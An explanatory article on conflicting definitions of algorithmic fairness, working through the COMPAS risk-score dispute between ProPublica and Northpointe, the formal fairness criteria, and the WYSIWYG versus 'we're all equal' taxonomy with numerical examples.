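# Conflicting definitions of fairness in AI and their uneven effects on population subgroups

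## How one risk score was judged both fair and unfair

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, rank or select people do so justly, and how to tell. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort applicants, and courts to judge whether a defendant can safely go home before trial. Researchers have defined fairness in many ways. Most definitions compare one group of people with another, but they compare different things about them, so a system can meet one definition and fail another. The definition an institution adopts therefore affects who is harmed by the system's mistakes.

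The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk scores that the US company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, sells to courts and prison services. In 2016 journalists examined the records of one Florida county and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, but the company examined the same records and concluded that the scores were not biased.

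### What each side measured

The dispute began in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an article about the COMPAS risk-scoring software by ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation. COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide on release before trial, while some judges elsewhere saw them at sentencing. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal of one year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. A judge who had read his high score for violent crime rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later cut the term to 18 months and said that this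 would probably have been the sentence without the COMPAS score.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists tested the score. They obtained the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted a prediction of reoffending as correct if the person was arrested again within two years, excluding arrests for traffic tickets and some minor municipal offences. Both sides used arrests as the measure, although an arrest is an imperfect record of a crime. The records covered a long enough period to check the predictions for 7,214 people.

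Sorting people into two classes by a score from 1 to 10 requires a threshold, the value above which a score counts as a warning. ProPublica set it at 4, so that medium and high scores both counted, because Northpointe's own guide said that such scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. Every defendant then falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix, according to whether their score was above the threshold and whether they were arrested again. In this table, "positive" means only that the system predicted the outcome, whether or not the outcome is welcome.

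| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The table also gives the base rate, the share of each group recorded as having the outcome. It was 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

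ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again and then compared their COMPAS scores. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. This share, called the false positive rate, was about twice as high for Black defendants. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated as low risk, was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

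Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* used the journalists' own data samples and rejected the finding of racial bias. The company grouped defendants by score and then compared their outcomes, using a different share from the same table. Among flagged defendants, 63.0% of the Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59.1% of the white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest. Northpointe also argued that the score ranked people equally well within each race, and ProPublica had found much the same. When two defendants of the same race were drawn at random, the one with the higher score reoffended sooner 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% of the time for Black defendants.

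Across the whole scale, white and Black defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate, so a judge could interpret a score the same way for both groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases and found that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

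The two sides argued over which comparisons mattered. Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It added that ProPublica's error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice, who know a defendant's score but cannot yet know the outcome. In its reply, ProPublica agreed that a group with more re-arrests would get more high scores, but said this was "not the whole story". Its complaint concerned people who had stayed out of trouble but whom the courts might have treated more harshly because of a wrong label.

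ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* offered two further pieces of evidence. In a regression that held criminal history, age, sex and later re-arrest constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. ProPublica also cited the likelihood ratio, which is the share flagged among people with a new arrest divided by the share flagged among people without one. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. That does not follow, because the ratio measures how far a flag should move an estimate away from the group's base rate, and the two groups had different base rates. In ProPublica's own counts, flagged Black defendants were re-arrested at a slightly higher rate than flagged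 white defendants.

Northpointe also objected to the threshold. When ProPublica raised it to flag only scores of 8 to 10, the gap widened, and Black defendants who were not arrested again were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked every possible threshold and found unequal error rates across the range. She also found that, at ProPublica's threshold and above, flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to be arrested again. Neither side's result therefore depended on choosing a favourable threshold.

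Other specialists in risk assessment sided with the company. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to the original article, blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics. Their criticism did not eliminate the difference in error rates, however. According to Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, the two sides disagreed about how to measure racial bias, not about the facts or the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error that neither side had raised in how ProPublica assembled its two-year samples. The base rates above are therefore best read as describing ProPublica's file, not Broward County.

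By the end of 2016, four groups of researchers had shown that no realistic score could satisfy both sides' definitions of fairness when base rates were unequal. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that Broward County did not change how it used COMPAS.

### The definitions as formulas

Each side's measure corresponds to a formal definition of fairness. In what follows, $A$ is a person's group, and $a$ and $b$ are two such groups. $Y$ is the outcome, 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. $S$ is the score, and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision, which is 1 (a flag) when $S$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ is the share of people in group $a$ who are flagged.

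ProPublica's finding amounts to a failure of equalized odds, a definition from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The formula requires that, among people with the same outcome $y$, the same share of each group is flagged. For $y=0$, this equalises false positive rates. For $y=1$, it equalises true positive rates and therefore false negative rates, since the two add up to 100%. Chouldechova calls this requirement error rate balance.

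Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the better outcome, such as borrowers who repay. They write the better outcome as 1, so their formula keeps only the case $y=1$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

Applying equal opportunity to COMPAS requires swapping the labels, so that the better outcome, having no new arrest, counts as the positive one. COMPAS would then satisfy equal opportunity if it rated equal shares of the Black and white defendants who had no new arrest as low risk. It gave that rating to 55% of these Black defendants and 77% of these white defendants.

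Northpointe's defence rested on predictive parity:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

Predictive parity requires that, among people who are flagged, the same share of each group goes on to have the outcome. Its formula swaps the outcome and the decision in the conditional probability used for equalized odds. For COMPAS, the two groups' shares were 63% and 59%, a gap near the limit of what chance alone might produce in samples of this size.

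Calibration makes a similar demand of every value of the score, with no threshold involved:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) = s \quad \text{for every score } s$$

A risk score is calibrated if, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. COMPAS gives ranks from 1 to 10 instead of percentages, so researchers tested whether people with the same rank were re-arrested at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova found COMPAS approximately calibrated by this test.

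A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity, because a flag covers everyone above the threshold, whatever their exact score. In Broward County, Black defendants were spread evenly over the ten scores, while white defendants clustered at the low end. Flagged Black defendants would therefore tend to have somewhat higher scores than flagged white defendants, and a somewhat higher re-arrest rate, even if each score corresponded to the same re-arrest rate in both groups.

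Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, leaves the outcome out altogether:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Statistical parity requires a tool to flag each group at the same rate. One can check this on the day of the decision, without waiting two years to see who is rearrested. COMPAS fell far short, flagging 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, but neither ProPublica nor Northpointe based its argument on this comparison. Chouldechova thought the criterion was hard to justify for predicting reoffending and better suited to hiring or university admissions.

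Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express it as a limit on how differently a system may treat any two people, $x$ and $x'$:

$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

Dwork and colleagues' rule requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar decisions. Here $d$ measures how different two people are for that task, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which person $x$ receives each possible decision, and $D$ is the distance between two such sets. The rule requires that $D$ be no greater than $d$, so if two defendants are 0.1 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most ten percentage points. A fixed threshold can break this rule, because one person may have no chance of being flagged while another with nearly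 the same score is certain to be. Dwork and colleagues therefore use decisions that involve chance.

The rule can't be applied until someone specifies $d$, the measure of how alike two people are. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose the measure publicly and leave it open to revision, and they considered obtaining it one of the hardest parts of their framework. Nobody had such a measure for COMPAS, yet *Machine Bias* drew much of its force from comparing individuals. Police had arrested both Dylan Fugett and Bernard Parker for drug possession. Fugett, who had an earlier attempted burglary, scored 3, while Parker, who had once resisted arrest without violence, scored 10. Police later arrested Fugett on drug charges three more times, but not Parker. Showing that these scores breached individual fairness, as they appear to, would require an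 agreed measure of how alike the two men were when they entered the jail.

### Protected groups and subgroups

All these definitions except individual fairness require comparing groups. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, by which someone compares a system's decisions. A subgroup is a smaller population within a protected group, such as Black women, or across several, such as parents of every race. The formulas do not specify which groups to compare, and whether COMPAS is judged fair depends on that choice.

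A high-risk rating, for instance, did not mean the same likelihood of reoffending for women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Other instruments may share the problem. Chouldechova cites early findings that the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a score for federal offenders, was calibrated by race but not by sex.

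None of this shows in the figures by race, because a rate for a whole group is an average over the people in it. A group's false positive rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, each weighted by the subgroup's share of the members who never had the outcome:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{group}} = \sum_k w_k \, \text{FPR}_k$$

Suppose that 800 men and 200 women in one group had no new arrest, and that the system wrongly flagged 25% of the men and 45% of the women. That is 200 men and 90 women, or 29% of the group. If the system wrongly flagged 29% of the men and 29% of the women in a second group, the two groups would have the same overall rate. Comparing those rates would not show that women in the first group fared much worse than anyone else. The larger subgroup also has more influence on the average. The sample for ProPublica's regression had 4,997 men and 1,175 women, so a figure for all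 defendants mostly reflects the results for men.

False positive rates probably differ by age as well. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score, with race, sex and criminal history held constant. The 44.9% false positive rate for Black defendants covers both young and old defendants, whose separate rates may well differ widely.

Broad categories can hide opposite differences between groups. In ProPublica's regression, Black defendants had higher odds of a medium or high score than similar white defendants, while Hispanic defendants had lower odds. Combining them into a single non-white category would have partly cancelled out these differences. The debate instead left out Hispanic defendants and everyone else who was neither Black nor white, together about 15% of the 7,214 people. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of pretrial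 risk scores, was intended to fill part of that gap by focusing on Hispanic defendants.

Finer categories contain fewer people, which makes the estimates less certain. In the same regression, the margin of error for Native American defendants was about eleven times as wide as for Black defendants, too wide to tell with any confidence whether COMPAS scored Native American defendants more harshly than white defendants.

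## The taxonomy of Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute checked the scores against arrest records. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, those records misstate who reoffended, and every error rate and re-arrest rate computed from them is inaccurate. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built a taxonomy of fairness definitions around this problem. They argued that definitions conflict because each rests on a belief, seldom stated, about how recorded data relate to the quality on which a decision should depend. They call that quality a construct and the belief a worldview. Stating the worldview makes it possible to prove what a given method achieves.

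### From ability to admission

Their running example is a college admissions office that wants applicants with potential. The office might think potential depends on intelligence, diligence and grit, which roughly means passion and perseverance towards a goal. It cannot observe these traits, only test scores, school grades and perhaps a questionnaire on which applicants rate their own grit.

Friedler and colleagues represent each stage as a space, meaning a set of points with a distance between every two. In the construct space, an applicant's position depends on their real qualities, and applicants are close together if they are alike in the qualities that matter for admission. Measurement maps each applicant to a point in the observed space, where distances depend on grades and scores. The college's rule then maps that point to one in the decision space, which may contain only "admit" and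 "reject" or a finer range of outcomes, such as predicted college grades.

The same stages apply to other tasks. An employer wants to know how well a candidate understands the job but looks at years of experience instead. For tools such as COMPAS, the paper pairs the construct "propensity to commit crime" with the observation "family history of crime". The observation can evidently be a poor measure of the construct, since a defendant whose parents went to prison has a worse family history through no act of their own.

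### Distortion and group skew

To say how faithfully one space reproduces another, Friedler and colleagues compare distances. The distortion of a mapping $f$ from space $X$ to space $Y$ is the smallest number $\rho$ for which

$$|d_X(p,q) - d_Y(f(p), f(q))| \le \rho \quad \text{for every pair } p, q$$

Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the distances in the two spaces. If two applicants are 5 points apart in real ability and 15 points apart on the test, the test has changed their distance by 10. Distortion is the largest such change over all pairs, so one badly mismeasured pair is enough to make it high.

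The "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) worldview is the assumption that distortion between the construct space and the observed space is very small, say 0.01. Some combination of grades and scores would then put applicants in almost the same order, and almost the same distance apart, as their real abilities would. Within this worldview, standard statistical methods can handle ordinary random error, which affects everyone alike.

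Structural bias is error that affects some groups more than others. The paper measures it by group skew:

$$\sigma = \frac{\rho_b}{\rho_w}$$

The numerator, $\rho_b$, is the change in the distances between groups, with each group treated as a single point. The denominator, $\rho_w$, is the change in the shape of each group, averaged across the groups. If the change between groups is 20 and the average change within them is 4, the skew is 5. A mapping is structurally biased when its skew exceeds a limit that the analyst sets. Friedler and colleagues give the example of the SAT, the US college entrance test. They cite research that found its verbal questions worked differently for African American students, which cast doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

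Skew can also enter later, between the observed space and the decision space, and the paper calls this direct discrimination. Non-discrimination is the absence of skew over the whole mapping from the construct space to the decision space. A college can therefore apply its rule to all recorded scores in the same way and still discriminate, because the test has already widened the gap between the groups.

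### We're all equal, in two senses

Nobody can compute the skew between construct and observation, because nobody can see the construct. People who suspect structural bias therefore usually add a further assumption, "we're all equal" or WAE. It holds that any two groups $X_i$ and $X_j$ have nearly the same distribution in the construct space:

$$W(X_i, X_j) < \epsilon$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other group's. WAE concerns only the groups as wholes, so individuals may still differ by any amount.

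The axiom has a factual reading and a moral one. On the factual reading, the groups have the same abilities, and any gap in the records comes from bad measurement. On the moral reading, the groups may differ at the time of the decision, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school, and the college should decide as if they did not differ. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics that follows is the same.

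Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, report that average scores on the mathematics section of the SAT in 2015 were 428 for Black test-takers, 457 for Latino, 534 for white and 598 for Asian test-takers. An admissions office that holds WYSIWYG would treat the 106-point gap between the Black and white averages as a real difference in preparation, while one that holds the factual version of WAE would treat it as an error in the test. Zehlike and colleagues note that observers often trace the gap to racial and class inequalities early in life. This explanation supports the moral version of WAE better than the factual one, because unequal schooling can leave students less prepared in mathematics, and a sound test would reflect that.

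Friedler and colleagues use three college admissions policies to illustrate the choice of axiom. A college that rewards achievement at the time of admission could hold either view, since it may trust its tests or attribute group differences to culturally loaded questions. A college that looks for potential at birth has the same choice. But a college that aims to act as a social equaliser, admitting applicants of every class at about the same rate, has thereby chosen WAE. The paper connects these policies with the work of the economist John Roemer, who sees such disagreements as being about when in a person's life society should stop equalising opportunity and start holding people responsible for their own choices and effort.

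### What the theorems guarantee

The paper defines a mechanism as a rule that turns observations into decisions. The rule must use every available decision, so a college's policy of rejecting everyone does not count. An individual fairness mechanism nearly preserves the distances between people when it maps the observed space to the decision space. A group fairness mechanism gives all groups nearly the same distribution of decisions, which for yes/no decisions is demographic parity.

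Theorem 4.1 concerns individual fairness, the requirement that people who are close in the construct space receive close decisions. Suppose that two applicants' real qualities are at most $\epsilon$ apart. Under WYSIWYG, measurement changes their distance by at most $\delta$, and an individual fairness mechanism changes it by at most a further $\delta'$. Their decisions can then differ by at most

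$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + \delta + \delta'$$

If two applicants really differ by 0.05, and the measurement adds an error of 0.01 and the mechanism a tolerance of 0.02, their decisions are at most 0.08 apart. This guarantee fails if the measurement is structurally biased, because the mechanism uses only the recorded distances. If a test puts two equally able applicants 0.3 apart, a mechanism that follows the test will keep them about 0.3 apart.

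Admissions offices, however, either accept or reject each applicant, and Theorem 4.2 shows that such yes-or-no decisions violate individual fairness even under WYSIWYG. If a college admits some applicants and rejects others, two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1,200 on the SAT, an applicant with 1,190 is rejected and one with 1,200 is admitted. A different cut-off would separate another similar pair. The proof assumes that applicants fill the range without gaps. If nobody scored between 1,100 and 1,250, the college could put its cut-off there and treat all similar applicants alike, but a large pool of applicants rarely leaves such a gap.

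Theorem 4.2 is consistent with Theorem 4.1, because a rule with only two outputs cannot preserve small distances and so is not an individual fairness mechanism. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by making decisions partly random.

Theorem 4.3 gives the corresponding guarantee for groups. If WAE holds with groups at most $\epsilon$ apart, and a group fairness mechanism keeps their decisions at most $\epsilon'$ apart, then

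$$\sigma \le \frac{\max(\epsilon, \epsilon')}{\delta}$$

where $\sigma$ is the skew from construct to decision. This $\delta$ is a small amount of random noise that Friedler and colleagues add to the data so that the denominator of the skew never reaches zero. If the groups are 0.02 apart in ability and 0.03 apart in decisions, and the noise is 0.1, the skew is at most 0.3. With noise of 0.01 the limit would be 3, so the strength of the guarantee depends on a number that the analyst picks.

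The theorem holds because the groups start out together and end up together, so any change in their positions during measurement does not matter. For the same reason, it sets no condition on which members of a group get the places, and a college that filled each group's share by drawing lots would satisfy it. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, describe a worse possibility, in which a system meets demographic parity by predicting carefully for one group and at random for the other. Able members of the second group would then lose places to less able ones, even though the two groups had equal acceptance rates.

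### Separating features from decisions

The 2016 model allows for error in what a college knows about applicants, but it has only one space for outcomes, even though outcomes also have to be measured. In 2021 the three researchers published a revision with four spaces, two for features (the information that goes into a decision) and two for decisions. Grit is a construct feature, and a test score is an observed one. How well a student would really do in college is a construct decision, and their grade average after the first year is the observed one. For COMPAS, questionnaire answers are observed features and a new arrest is the observed outcome.

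In the revised taxonomy, each axiom can hold for features, decisions, both or neither. The taxonomy classifies a fairness measure by what its user must assume about decisions, and an algorithm by what its user must assume about features. A user who checks a measure against recorded outcomes is relying on those outcomes and so assumes WYSIWYG for decisions, while a user willing to overrule them to equalise the groups assumes WAE. Likewise, training a model on unaltered data means assuming WYSIWYG for features, and changing the data first usually means assuming WAE.

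| Approach | Assumption about decisions | Assumption about features |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | WAE | Depends on the algorithm; WYSIWYG if it uses the data unaltered |
| Equalized odds | WYSIWYG | Usually WYSIWYG |
| Individual fairness | Usually WYSIWYG | Usually WYSIWYG |
| Data pre-processing | Depends on the measure; WAE if the aim is demographic parity | WAE |

Equalized odds compares groups, as demographic parity does, but it falls under WYSIWYG because it relies on recorded outcomes. A defendant predicted to reoffend counts as a false positive only if the records show no new arrest, so errors in the records can make the count wrong. Individual fairness falls under WYSIWYG in practice because Dwork and colleagues' rule needs a measure of how alike two people truly are, and someone who lacks one will normally use the recorded features.

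Pre-processing means changing the training data before the model learns from it. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) links this approach to WAE. Its method estimates what people's recorded features would have been if race or sex had not affected them, and bases decisions on those estimates. Many other methods combine the axioms by equalising the rates of favourable decisions while training on unaltered features, thus assuming WAE for decisions and WYSIWYG for features. These assumptions are compatible, since one can believe that test scores are sound and that past admissions decisions were not.

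Later work has often used the taxonomy more loosely. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (2024) assigns demographic parity to WAE, equalized odds to WYSIWYG, and equal opportunity to the common ground. By the 2021 rule, equal opportunity belongs with equalized odds, since it also depends on the recorded outcome. Some other methods do fall between the two worldviews. When Zehlike and colleagues classified methods for fair ranking, such as ordering applicants for interview, many fitted neither worldview because they optimised a blend of fairness and usefulness. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) had already represented the blend with a parameter $\theta$ that runs from 0 for WYSIWYG to 1 for WAE.

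### How well the pairings hold up

WYSIWYG is an assumption about the accuracy of measurement, while WAE is an assumption about the groups themselves. Either can hold with or without the other, so there are four possible situations. Many papers nonetheless present the two as opposites.

| | Accurate measurement | Structurally biased measurement |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups equal in the construct** | Both kinds of mechanism have their guarantee | Only the group mechanism has its guarantee |
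| **Groups differ in the construct** | Only the individual mechanism has its guarantee | Neither has its guarantee |

The bottom right cell presents a difficulty, which Friedler and colleagues discuss. Suppose that one group is better prepared than the other, and that a biased test exaggerates the difference. A group fairness mechanism erases the whole gap, including the real part, so members of the better-prepared group lose places to less able applicants. An individual fairness mechanism reproduces the whole gap, including the false part, so the less-prepared group fares worse than its abilities warrant. The paper nonetheless concludes that under structural bias only group mechanisms achieve non-discrimination. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, take this to mean that only group mechanisms can achieve it, and that they are guaranteed to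 do so only if WAE also holds, which is as much as the proofs support.

In the top left cell, both axioms hold without conflict. The groups are equal and the records are accurate, so treating similar people similarly also produces similar rates for the groups, as Dwork and colleagues had already proved. Dunkelau and Duong point out that the axioms contradict each other only when the recorded data show a difference between groups. People seldom argue about fairness where the records show no such difference, which probably explains why the literature came to treat the axioms as conflicting.

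Whether the measurement is accurate also depends on the construct one picks. Dunkelau and Duong examined software that predicts which students are at risk so that a university can offer them help. They accepted that grading is biased but still chose WYSIWYG, and with it equalized odds, reasoning that a student's final average follows from grades already given. That is correct if the construct is the final average, but if it is what the student has learned, the biased grades violate WYSIWYG. This may do little harm when the prediction is used to offer extra teaching, but students whom graders underrate would lose out if an employer used it.

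The pairing of worldviews with kinds of mechanism is weaker than the theorems suggest. Friedler and colleagues note in passing that individual fairness can still work when measurement is biased, if someone supplies the mapping from construct to observation. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, in effect builds an argument on that exception. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600, and apply individual fairness to the adjusted scores. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) describes a related scheme, in which the same aptitude may appear as different recorded values for women and men, and people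 with equal aptitude must receive equal treatment.

Conversely, a college that regards the gap as the result of free choices could adopt equal calibration, which compares groups but does not correct for differences in their base rates. Binns concludes that the real conflict is between worldviews, and that each worldview has both an individual and a group version. The argument shows that individual fairness cannot simply be equated with WYSIWYG. Its weak point is the 100-point correction, which is an average and so gives too much to members of the group who met little adversity and too little to those who met a great deal. These members may well form identifiable subgroups.

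Binns also places equal false positive rates on the side of structural bias, while the 2021 taxonomy puts them under WYSIWYG. The taxonomy is right about measurement, because computing a false positive rate requires trusting the recorded outcome. Someone may still want equal error rates because they think a group has already suffered enough injustice, but that is a moral reason rather than a belief about the data.

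The double reading of WAE has the same problem of mixing factual and moral claims. Hertweck and colleagues separate the two by adding a potential space, which represents people's abilities at birth. They use the term "life's bias" for what happens between birth and the decision. Their example, taken from Binns, is a bank whose records show that women repay loans less often than men. Clerks may have been more lenient with men who paid late, which is a measurement error. Women are also more often single parents, which makes repayment harder, and this is life's bias. Correcting the records would remove the effect of the clerks' leniency but not the effect of single parenthood. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents the potential space alongside the two original axioms.

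Hertweck and colleagues then tested a moral version of the taxonomy's rule, under which demographic parity should be used if and only if groups have equal potential and either measurement or unjust circumstances produced the gap between them. They offered a counterexample to each direction of the rule. In one, discrimination has forced a group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop a severe disorder. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test shows who needs it. The cause of the gap is unjust, but treating both groups at equal rates would either withhold the therapy from babies who need it or give migraines to those who do not.

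In the other case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, by preference, and sending drones where they save the most lives makes the city group ten times as likely to survive. No injustice put anyone in the suburbs, but such a large difference in the chance of rescue still seems unfair. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this case is less robust, and they would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved. The therapy case is stronger, although it depends on a perfect test and on a treatment that nobody healthy would want, whereas most people who apply for jobs and loans want to be accepted. Together the cases show that the choice of definition depends on what the decision does for the people who receive it, as well as on the cause of the gap.

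### Disparity amplification

The 2016 definitions are hard to apply, because group skew requires comparing the shapes of whole spaces. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, replaced it with a simpler test. Write $Y'$ for the construct, such as whether a person really reoffends, and keep $Y$ for the record and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision. In this notation WAE means that $Y'$ is independent of the group $A$, and WYSIWYG means that $Y' = Y$. For yes/no decisions, a model exhibits disparity amplification if

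$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b)| > |P(Y'=1 \mid a) - P(Y'=1 \mid b)|$$

The gap between the groups is larger in the decisions than in reality. A real difference can justify a difference in treatment, but only one of the same size.

Yeom and Tschantz say that a worldview motivates a fairness test when every model that passes the test is free of disparity amplification and every perfectly accurate model passes. They measure accuracy against the construct and average it over the two groups, so that a large group cannot outweigh a small one.

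Demographic parity always meets the first condition because it allows no gap in decisions. It meets the second only under WAE. If the groups really differ by $g$, a model with equal decision rates has an accuracy of at most $1 - g/2$.

Equalized odds needs WYSIWYG. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the groups' base rates, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, which equalized odds makes the same for both groups. Then

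$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b) = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_a - p_b)$$

The first bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in decisions cannot exceed the gap in base rates. If the records are accurate, the gap in base rates is real, and the decisions do not amplify it. If the records are biased, the gap in decisions may be as large as the false gap in the records, and checking for equalized odds will not detect the bias.

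Predictive parity reverses the relation. Let $v$ be the share with the outcome among people who get a yes, and $u$ the share among people who get a no. Yeom and Tschantz require both shares to be equal across groups, a stricter version than the one Northpointe relied on. Then

$$p_a - p_b = (v - u)\,\big(P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b)\big)$$

Now the gap in decisions is at least as large as the gap in base rates, and nothing limits how much larger it can be. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 in group A and 400 in group B would pass the course. A college admits 990 applicants from A, of whom 596 would pass, and ten from B, of whom six would pass. In both groups, about 60% of those admitted and about 40% of those rejected would pass. The college therefore meets predictive parity, apart from rounding, while admitting 99% of group A and 1% of group B.

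COMPAS shows a milder form of this. In ProPublica's file, the shares of Black and white defendants with a new arrest differed by 12 percentage points, but the shares COMPAS flagged differed by 24. Even if the arrest records were completely reliable, COMPAS doubled the disparity at ProPublica's threshold, although it came close to predictive parity.

Yeom and Tschantz argue from their result for equalized odds over predictive parity. The strength of this argument depends on the case for treating disparity amplification as the harm to avoid, and they state that disparity amplification does not capture other kinds of discrimination. For example, if half of each group deserves a yes, a model could be always right about one group and always wrong about the other. Half of each group would still get a yes, so there would be no amplification, even though every member of one group would get the wrong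 decision. Yeom and Tschantz also leave open whether another criterion, combined with another worldview, would motivate predictive parity.

Neither WAE nor WYSIWYG is likely to hold exactly, so Yeom and Tschantz added a family of hybrid worldviews. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives the fraction of the recorded gap that is real:

$$\text{real gap} = \alpha \times \text{recorded gap}$$

The matching test requires the gap in decisions to be at most $\alpha$ times the recorded gap. At $\alpha = 0$ this is demographic parity. At $\alpha = 1$ it is weaker than equalized odds, because it limits the difference in overall rates but not the errors. Setting $\alpha$ too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high allows decisions to amplify the recorded gap.

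The formula leaves out cases in which the recorded gap is smaller than the real one, since $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1. It also ignores the gap's direction, so a model that favoured the other group by the same amount would pass.

### One recorded gap under three worldviews

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone capable of completing its course. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and an entrance test passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Assume that the test is accurate for group A and that its only possible error is to fail capable members of group B. The real gap in capability between the groups might then be 0, 10 or 20 percentage points, with 600, 500 or 400 capable applicants in group B.

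The table gives the highest accuracy the college could reach with three admissions policies, each of which admits 60% of group A. An asterisk marks disparity amplification.

| Real gap | $\alpha$ | Admit 60% of B | Admit 50% of B | Admit 40% of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 100% | 95%* | 90%* |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 95% | 100% | 95%* |
| 20 points | 1 | 90% | 95% | 100% |

If the real gap is zero, following the test means rejecting 200 capable members of group B. If the real gap is 20 points, admitting equal shares means admitting 200 members of group B who are not ready for the course. The two mistakes lower accuracy equally but harm different people. The first denies places to capable applicants, and the second admits unprepared students, who may fail and leave with debts.

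If the real gap is 10 points, admitting both groups at equal rates brings in 100 unprepared members of group B, while following the test excludes 100 capable ones. This is the bottom right cell of the earlier table, where neither mechanism has a guarantee. A college that didn't know which row it was in could admit 50% of group B and keep its ceiling at 95% or higher in every row, but it would amplify disparity if the groups were in fact equal.

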